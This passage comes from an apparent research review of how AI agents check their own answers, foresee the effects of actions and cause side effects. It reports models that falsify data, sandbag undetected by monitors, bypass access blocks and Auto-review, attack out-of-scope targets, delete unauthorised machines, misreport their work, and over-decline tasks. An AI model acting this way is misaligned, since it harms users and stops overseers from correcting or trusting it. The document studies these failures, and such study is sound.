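R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the largest of the five models and was no better than chance at judging its own answers. Phalod takes this as evidence that neither scale nor reasoning training is enough. However, the model also got only 27.8% of the science questions right, barely better than random guessing, since most of the questions have four options. The test scored each option directly and took the verdict from the next word, so the model couldn't reason before answering, as it was trained to do. Its failure probably reflects this format more than the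 effects of reasoning training.

Among these five models, self-verification tracked accuracy much more closely than it tracked size. The rankings by accuracy and by self-verification are identical on TruthfulQA, and on ARC only two nearly equal models swap places. Higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC, so this is modest evidence that task skill and self-verification improve together on the same questions.

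The four models that did better than chance on ARC all judged their answers less well on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B originally gave its chosen answer predicted whether the answer was correct better than its later verdict did (AUROC 0.742 against 0.667), so reviewing the answer discarded some of the information the model already had.

### Errors that come from a misconception

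A model that makes a slip in arithmetic will often get a different result when it repeats the calculation, but a misconception is more likely to persist. Suppose an agent believes that deleting a file from a synchronised folder removes only the local copy. It relies on this belief both to plan a clean-up and to review the plan, so the review finds nothing wrong. Two hundred plans by the same agent might all contain the same mistake, and comparing them would not expose it.

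*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a new session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To find out whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

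All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, for example, would accept about 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own. This helps explain Lu and colleagues' finding that capable models wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and their model family. The greater difficulty of the capable models' remaining errors could also explain part of that finding, but difficulty cannot explain Jin and colleagues' result, which compares models on the same errors.

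When Jin and colleagues asked the model to retry questions it had answered wrongly, without showing it the first answer, it repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of self-correction, depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and still accepted by the model, while only 1.5% to 5.9% were correct.

A narrower check worked somewhat better. The researchers had the model identify the smallest visible difference between the original answer and a rival answer, such as which side of the body a shadow appears on. In a new session, the model examined the image for that feature alone, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The rates of wrongly accepted answers in this study may be unusually high, since the same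 models accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images.

Tsui's blind spot is a different failure, since models can correct the same errors in a user's message. It was about equally large across model families and sizes. Prompting a model to look again can fix this kind of failure because the model already has the knowledge it needs. A second look cannot fix a misconception unless it brings in something new, such as a test result, a document or another model's answer. In mathematics, a solver can often get this new information by putting a proposed answer back into the equation, which may be why Gemini could reject a wrong answer it had given 124 times.

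### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Checking can be easier than answering even for facts, although Song and colleagues found no gain on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found large gaps between models' ability to check facts and their ability to recall them, but only when a model had seen a fact often enough to recognise it and not often enough to recall it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could state it. With more training, most of them learned to do both and the gap closed.

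Newer commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor recognise answers that had little coverage. They could recognise answers with more coverage, and with still more they could usually recall them too.

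For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time, for an average accuracy of 84%. The 50% and 84% figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would judge half of the statements correctly but would almost never produce the right score. Still, the model clearly had some knowledge that it could not reliably recall.

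This does not contradict the trivia result, because the two studies use the same term for different measurements. Davidson and colleagues' main tests used false statements that came from outside the model, as a user's claims would. Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers. A model may easily reject a random false score but still accept the false score it remembers. In that case, recognising facts better than it recalls them would help the model check a user's claims, but not its own.

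More reasoning effort did not close the gap. It made little difference to recall or to overall accuracy in judging statements, but it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. The smaller models in both commercial families judged less accurately than the larger ones, but their gaps were wider because their recall was lower by an even larger margin. A wide gap is therefore not necessarily a sign of good verification.

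Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts halfway through training. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. An agent checking whether a server setting is current could make the same mistake if its training data contained both the old and new values but no statement that the old one was out of date.

### Claims about work that a model did not do

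Besides missing errors, a model can misreport its check, for instance by telling a user that it ran a test suite when the command failed to start. This is separate from calibration. If the code happened to work, the model's confidence in it would be justified, but its account of what it did would still be false.

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a test of how often models falsely claim, in the final message of a coding task, that they completed an action, had access to a tool, verified their work or were still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims and left out the standard instructions that its products use to prevent them, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

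The difference was larger, about tenfold, in the test with the unavailable search tool. A later appendix gives failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a nearly fifty-fold difference. OpenAI had slightly updated the tests by then, so the ratio seems to depend heavily on the version. In both versions, Sol often did not tell users that it had been unable to search.

These comparisons involve different releases, but one of them suggests that changes in training mattered more for truthful reporting than general capability did. On the updated coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. Yet the two performed comparably on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse at debugging AI research.

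More time did not make Astra more truthful either. OpenAI gave it simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. Its rate of failing to mention the missing search tool stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%, slightly above the 1.6% at maximum reasoning effort. These rates are so low that the test could hardly have detected a further improvement.

The improvement was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions and had both models continue from the same point. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 19.5% of Sol's continuations and 13.6% of Astra's. These figures cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity examples. It also lists deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that declined.

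The safety organisation Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. But in Apollo's tests, Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, including in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of how the model would act elsewhere.

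A model that exaggerates its success may have misjudged its results or misreported them, and the claim alone does not show which. The remedies differ, because a reviewer can use a log of commands to find that a reported test never ran, but has to examine the experiment itself to find a mistaken conclusion.

A model can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, seemed able to do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. OpenAI also warns that someone who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming on safety research or lacks the ability. A test that looks only for false statements could miss deliberate underperformance.

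## Predicting the consequences of an action before taking it

Unlike a wrong report, a wrong action can't always be corrected by reviewing the work afterwards. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They reported this truthfully, but the traveller was left without a flight.

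Psychologists have long held that intelligent behaviour depends on trying out actions mentally. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms do this using a small-scale model of the world that they carry in their heads. Researchers still dispute whether language models contain anything similar.

### The steps of a check

Checking an action's consequences takes four steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. The table shows each step for the agent clearing old files off a shared server.

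| Step | What a careful agent does | What happens without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the action may matter | Pauses before deleting files, though not before listing them | It deletes as readily as it lists, and never reaches the later steps |
| Predict the effects | Works out that the backups need a key stored in one of the files | It pauses, finds nothing wrong and deletes the key |
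| Judge whether anyone can undo them | Finds that the key has no second copy | It treats permanent deletion like moving a file to an archive |
| Act, check further, ask or stop | Asks the owner of the key | It describes the danger and deletes the file anyway |

The second step is hard when the harm is indirect. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the example of a database change that does what the user asked but silently removes a rule that other services depend on.

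The right response in the fourth step depends on what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that an agent ask the user when an instruction lacks a necessary detail, and run one limited check when it can't confirm the current state of a system. If the action would create a commitment that nobody has clearly approved, the agent should explain the consequences and request approval.

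### When a check is worth its cost

An agent that investigated every action would get little done. If p is the probability that an action causes harm, L the cost of the harm and C the cost of a check, checking pays when

p × L > C

Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and a check costs $5. The expected loss is $20, so the agent should check. An agent that puts the chance at 0.3% calculates an expected loss of $3 and skips the check. Over 1,000 such deletions, it saves $5,000 on checks and causes about $20,000 of damage. The agent applied the rule correctly and knew how large the loss would be, but it skipped the checks because its probability estimate was poorly calibrated.

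The agent's estimate was off by only 1.7 percentage points, which would be an excellent calibration error in most of the tests described earlier. But here the estimate has to fall on the correct side of a 0.5% threshold (5/1,000). An agent that estimated a 10% chance would be further from the truth but would still make the right decision.

The rule holds only if a check always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a share e of the harm, checking is worthwhile when e × p × L > C. A check that catches one harmful deletion in five is worth 0.2 × $20 = $4, less than it costs. An agent reviewing its own misconception may catch no more than that, so it would gain more by inspecting the server or asking a colleague.

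*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into a program that decides how closely to check each action. The program can run the action directly, verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the system or request human approval. When it ranked actions only by their probability of failure, 14.8% of simulated jobs included a serious failure. When it also weighed severity, using the same amount of computing, the figure fell to 7.0%. The figure was 15.5% when the program had only ordinary verification available and so could not match the check to whether the action was reversible.

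Replacing calibrated probabilities with raw ones raised the rate of serious failures by only 1.2 percentage points. However, every version used the same amount of compute for checks, so bad probabilities could lead the program to check the wrong actions but not to check less overall, which is what goes wrong in the deletion example. Zhang and colleagues also assumed how effective each kind of check would be, so their results compare rules but do not predict how well any of them would work in practice.

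### Agents with a simulator they seldom use

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that process images and text a simulator to see whether they would use it for foresight. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, handling objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task itself, so an agent could see exactly what an action would do without taking it.

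| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
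| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator, and by just a point or two. Qian and colleagues report that models use it less as scale or capability increases. That fits the GPT models and the two larger Qwen models, but the smallest Qwen model used it least of all, and Maverick, the larger Llama model, used it almost every time. Skipping a simulation is reasonable if a model can predict the result itself. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right to skip it, although it still failed more than half the tasks.

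Several models used simulation on fewer than 1% of questions about pictures. The simulator for these questions was a video generator that sometimes produced flawed images, so ignoring it may have been sensible.

When agents did use the simulator, they often used it badly. Some repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress, and others misread the result. Agents also tended to seek confirmation of a single guess instead of comparing several options. Forcing them to simulate before acting lowered average success on all four tasks. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because each simulation in the published procedure uses up one of a limited number of steps.

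In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models also often did not consult a predictor when it was optional. GPT-5.6-Terra consulted an optional predictor of safety risks in 25% of cases in digital office work and never in household tasks. The predictor was another copy of the same model, so it may have provided little new information.

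In a stricter arrangement, a program checked actions in advance and blocked those predicted to break a safety rule. Safety scores in the office tasks rose by 3 to 10 points for the four models tested, while the amount of text processed rose more than sixfold. In the household tasks, only one of the four models completed clearly more tasks safely.

Accurate foresight explains only part of the gains. When the researchers replaced the feedback to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 out of 100 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, as in the earlier tests of smartphone agents. Feedback from running each action in an isolated copy gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than the 85.1 from the model's own predictions.

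### What imagined outcomes add

Many agents have no simulator and instead predict for themselves what each action would do. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested how much this helps in a text game about household chores. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model was given four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. It wrote a prediction of what would follow each action, then used that prediction to rate the action from 1 to 9. A planning program with full information about the game identified the best choice.

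| Model | Best choice without predictions | With its own predictions | With the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 93.3% |

Seeing the true outcomes of actions helped all three models, so they could use good predictions. Their own predictions made almost no difference. In one case, the Llama model had just seen the CD it needed on a garbage can. It then imagined walking to the can, where it was already standing, and finding the CD there. This raised its rating of the useless walk above that of picking up the CD.

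The smallest model often made this mistake, predicting success for 86% of impossible actions. The larger models did so for 25% and 27%, but even their correct predictions did little to improve their choices, because they mostly flagged impossible actions that the models would have rated last anyway. Llama's choices did improve, by 5.0 points, when it read Qwen's predictions, which contained knowledge Llama lacked.

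Over whole games, however, predicting outcomes helped. Qwen completed 81.3% of games without predictions, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true outcomes. But when it went to a place where it had predicted it would find the object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time.

A reminder of what the agent had last seen at each destination, without any prediction, raised success to 87.3%, which was an improvement two-thirds as large as the one from predicting outcomes. Chen and Chen conclude that writing a prediction mainly restates, when the agent has to choose, information it already has, which saves it from searching a long history. The evidence comes mostly from Qwen, because the reminder added only 1.5 points for Gemma, too little to rule out chance. A bad move in this game usually only wastes time, so the result may not carry over to destructive actions.

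Considering more options does not necessarily lead to a better choice. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing the strategy game Diplomacy chose the move with the best predicted result. When the other players' upcoming moves were unknown to the model, considering more options increased the predicted gain but not the actual gain. If predictions contain errors, the highest one is often too optimistic, and each added option is another chance for such an overestimate.

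Madapathi's experiments test prediction separately from the decision to check an action's consequences, because the planning program always simulated each action and rejected those it predicted to be unsafe. The experiments used small artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, and no language models. One kind of predictor learned which variables affect which others. Its safety violations are measured on a scale where 0 is the result for a planner that knows the true system and 1 is the result for a planner that expects nothing to change.

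With 10 variables, the causal predictor scored 0.25 and the best ordinary predictor scored 0.31 (lower is better), a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for pairs of interventions that never occurred in training (0.18 against 0.28). With 20 variables, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53. But when the causal predictor had to construct its own variables, it did worse than the ordinary ones. Causal knowledge therefore helped when the predictor used the right variables, but even then a planner that always looked ahead caused avoidable harm.

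An earlier version of this study reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned no causal links. The old test had measured only whether a model predicted that a variable would have the value it was set to, including values outside the training range.

### Knowing when not to act

Liu and colleagues tested the last step directly, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. In each pair, the agent should act in the first task, while the second has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a "do not delete" label that the agent finds while working. To pass a pair, the agent has to act in the first task and explicitly decline or ask in the second, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%.

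None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. On average, they acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly in 59.1% of the others. The last column of the table shows how well a model distinguished the two kinds of task:

discrimination = z(share of correct abstentions) − z(share of needless abstentions)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model scores 0 if it abstains equally often in both kinds of task, and about 2 if it abstains on 84% of the tasks that require abstention and 16% of the others.

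| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Passed both | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 0.99 |

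Liu and colleagues conclude that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within a typical model, passing the task in a pair that called for action had a correlation of about −0.10 with passing the one that called for abstention. But the action tasks mainly test whether the agent took the required action, not how well it did the whole job. A model that tends to act will pass more of the action tasks and fail more of the abstention tasks, which lowers the correlation regardless of the model's ability.

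The discrimination scores suggest that more capable models are somewhat better at telling when to stop. GPT-4o, the oldest model, had the lowest score. Scores rose from 1.46 for the cheapest Claude model to 1.73 for the most capable, and from 1.49 to 2.06 between the two Gemini models. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and the models differ in more than size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as the older V3.2 but was more inclined to act.

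Some agents avoided causing harm only by luck. GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have abstained. The transfers failed because the simulated bank account did not contain enough money. A test that counted only completed transfers would have recorded no harm.

In other tasks, the warning appeared only while the agent was working. Of the failures in these tasks, 74% came after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. In 23% the agent never came across the warning, and in 3% it acted too early. Liu and colleagues describe this as mostly a failure to comply, not a lack of awareness.

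Saying that models proceeded after a warning may overstate how much they had noticed. Ten models received location records that put a person in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none questioned them. This counts as proceeding after the warning, though the models may not have recognised it. GPT-5.4 also counts, but it clearly recognised the warning, since it read out a label marking material as confidential and then produced the material anyway.

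A firm instruction to check for ambiguity, contradictions and irreversible effects raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on complete pairs from 40% to 63%, and its discrimination from 1.49 to 1.90. The researchers had written the instruction with the test's categories in mind. The same instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 59% to 51%, because that model began declining tasks it should have done.

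### Predicting effects or choosing to look

Agents often fail to check the consequences of an action before taking it, but checking alone doesn't solve the problem. Agents required to consult an accurate simulator did worse, and most of the late failures to abstain came after the warning was visible. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found something similar in agents that handle files. Qwen3 agents that wrote out their reasoning committed fewer violations at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, those without written reasoning inspected files nearly twice as often but made less use of what they saw.

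Larger models seem to have less trouble predicting the ordinary effects of their actions. In one of Chen and Chen's tests, models were told whether and how each action would work, but not what new objects it would reveal. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's choices by 7.2 points and those of the two larger models by only about 2.5. The rest of the benefit of knowing the true outcomes came from facts such as what a closed cupboard contained. Even a larger model can't deduce such facts from its training and has to look inside the cupboard to learn them. Distant effects remain difficult, however, since several of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested missed many more risks beyond the next step than within it.

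Larger models probably fall short mainly in choosing when to look and in acting on what they find. Greater scale should help where prediction is the limit, and in the file-handling experiment larger agents did commit fewer violations, both with and without written reasoning. More reasoning effort can help an agent combine facts it has already seen.

Neither gives an agent a reason to check for harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents have much the same incentive to act as models have to guess on tests, since a justified pause earns little or no credit. DeepSeek's shift towards acting, with almost no change in discrimination, is what such an incentive would produce. More training with this incentive could make agents better at predicting harm without making them more likely to check for it.

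## Harmful side effects across model sizes and generations

An agent can break something else while finishing a job. Before releasing a model, developers let it work in simulated offices and code projects and count the harmful side effects. These tests cover whole jobs instead of single decisions, and they cover newer models than most academic studies do. They are less useful for telling skills apart, because an agent may cause harm by predicting consequences poorly, failing to check for them, or going ahead despite knowing the risk.

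### Overwriting a user's changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test of accidental data destruction. The testers plant the user's changes and data where careless work would overwrite them. Suppose an agent reads a server's settings file to update it, a colleague adds three lines, and the agent then saves its own edited copy. The update works, but the colleague's lines are gone. A careful agent would notice that the file had changed and combine the two versions.

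GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the flagship, Terra is smaller and cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gives one score for avoiding overwrites and another for avoiding them while completing the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
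| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, larger models did better on both scores. If the scores are shares of tasks, Luna overwrote something in 27% of them and Sol, a larger model, in 17%. The second score measures whether the agent did the whole job safely, because an agent that did nothing would also avoid every overwrite. Even the best models managed this less than half the time.

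Sol, the new flagship, tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the combined score. Sol was slightly worse at avoiding damage, overwriting data in 17% of tasks compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. But it was slightly better at the work when each model is judged only on the tasks in which it overwrote nothing, completing 53% of them compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. For GPT-5.6, it dropped these prompts and tried to train the caution into the model, while also making it more autonomous. If GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 with the extra prompts, Sol might be the more careful model when both have the same prompts. But users get the model and its instructions together, and on this test the newer combination protected their data slightly less well.

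OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. In one simulated coding session, the user had authorised Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it chose three machines with other numbers, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files, all without asking. Sol later wrote that this might have destroyed unsaved work. A model with a good overwriting score could still make this kind of mistake, or delete home directories as in the cases OpenAI investigated the same month, because neither involves a conflicting edit.

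### Acting without permission at work

OpenAI ran a broader test for the GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026), using realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often a model caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

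Each model worked both with and without a confirmation policy. This is a written instruction that the agent must stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making purchases or sending certain messages.

| Outcome | Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | Without | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| | With | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
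| Unauthorised transaction | Without | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| | With | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | Without | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| | With | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | Without | 15.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| | With | 7.3% | 6.6% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | Without | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| | With | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

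Terra had the lowest overall rate of harmful side effects in the GPT-5.6 family under both conditions, while Sol, the largest model, had the highest once the policy was in place. This differs from the overwriting test, perhaps because avoiding an overwrite takes skill: the agent has to notice that a file has changed and merge two versions correctly. Avoiding an unauthorised purchase mostly requires asking first, and larger models seem to have less of an advantage in choosing when to ask. The three models may also have been trained differently, so Terra's lower rate may not be due to its size.

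The written policy cut the rate for every GPT-5.6 model by more than half, with a 57% drop for Sol, so it made more difference than the choice of model within the family. It helped most with transactions, where Sol's rate fell by 81%, and much less with data leaks, where it fell by 38%. An agent can easily recognise that a payment needs approval, but sharing a dashboard with too many people may not look like a leak.

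The table leaves out how many tasks the models completed and how often they asked for approval needlessly, so a low rate could reflect inaction or constant interruptions. Results on simpler cases are also weak evidence about harder ones. Sol scored 0.98 in the July tests for asking before financial transactions, but in September it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% with a confirmation policy in place.

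Astra did better without the policy than any GPT-5.6 model did with it. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, which may be why the written policy helped so little. Since users get the policy by default, they should expect an improvement from 8.0% to 3.0%, smaller than the improvement from 18.8% to 3.4% without it. With the policy, Astra was barely better than Terra on transactions and leaks, and most of its remaining advantage came from sending fewer unauthorised messages.

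### Pressing on after a barrier

In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing office work has just met a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" error or a notice that a content policy forbids something. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra's training had ended, so it could not have trained Astra on the test itself. The stakes were mostly low, and the agents ran without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

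A related test measures how often models try to get around Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second model blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI built another test after its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This test gave models extremely hard cybersecurity exercises and put an easier target nearby that was outside the assignment. In the updated versions of these tests, again at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 7.3% of runs and attacked the target outside the assignment in 59.6%. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were 4.3% and 19.7%.

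Limited ability could explain part of Luna's restraint in the cybersecurity test. About half of its attacks succeeded, compared with almost nine in ten of Sol's, and a model that can't find a way to attack is less likely to try. This explanation is less convincing for the blocked-command failures, because most of them consisted of trying a similar command, which takes no special skill.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did neither of these things in any run. GPT-6 Sol's improvement probably came from training, as with its more truthful reports, since it was not clearly better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly at respecting warnings, while GPT-6 Luna improved much more. In another test, agents could find a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol followed these instructions in 11%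 of the runs in which it found the board, and GPT-6 Luna never did. Larger models therefore had no consistent advantage in the new family either.

The percentages depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacking the forbidden target was 55.4% in the original system card, but 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement for what appears to be the same test. A result of zero also does not rule out occasional misbehavior, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 300 runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero does not show that the model would respect every limit in real use.

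The UK government's AI Security Institute found failures in Astra that OpenAI's test had missed. Its testers simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. A clear written rule made a large difference here, as it did with the confirmation policy.

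In the runs most likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning. It often asked for permission (81%), but asking gives little protection if the agent does not wait for a person to answer. Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), even in some cases where it had recognised that they were automated.

These results don't show whether longer reasoning makes an agent more careful, because the data-destruction and workplace tables give one score per model and the results on barriers are only for maximum effort.

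### Rarer failures in ordinary coding

The tests described so far provoke misbehaviour on purpose, so OpenAI's simulation based on its employees' past coding tasks gives a better idea of how often serious failures occur. Its monitor also flagged more serious misbehaviour, defined as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged this in 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). A similar comparison on 50,319 tasks produced 66 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

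In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour, fix failing software tests, and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every permission available on its connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. Nothing had gone wrong yet, but if the helper made a mistake, no permission limit or approval step would stop it.

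The monitor uses a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. This probably does not explain the whole fall, because changes to files and permissions are visible whatever the model writes.

### The releases after Astra

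OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on September 28. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model had acted deceptively in internal tests, taken actions without permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had missed the company's standards on scope, authorisation and reporting. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from *The New York Times*.

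The cancellation was a success for OpenAI's testing, but it makes trends based on system cards harder to interpret, because these reports cover the models that developers chose to release. If a developer discards its most reckless models, its releases can become steadily safer even though further training often makes models worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. In highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agent work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI systems.

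Capability rose without a clear gain in careful behaviour. This is only weak evidence that care has stopped improving, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored zero, the best possible score, on some of the earlier tests. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder over time, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are falling behind.

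### Anthropic's tests of reckless actions

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that Anthropic calls an action reckless if it ignores common-sense or explicitly stated safety limits. For that card, Anthropic ran two dedicated tests of whether models take destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. One placed models in a simulated system. The other started them partway through past sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which should make the situations more realistic.

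The results do not improve steadily from one release to the next. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview, and only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's behavioural tests overall. Anthropic concludes from its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity that the model is aware, while taking reckless and destructive actions, that they are transgressive. If so, better foresight alone would not prevent them.

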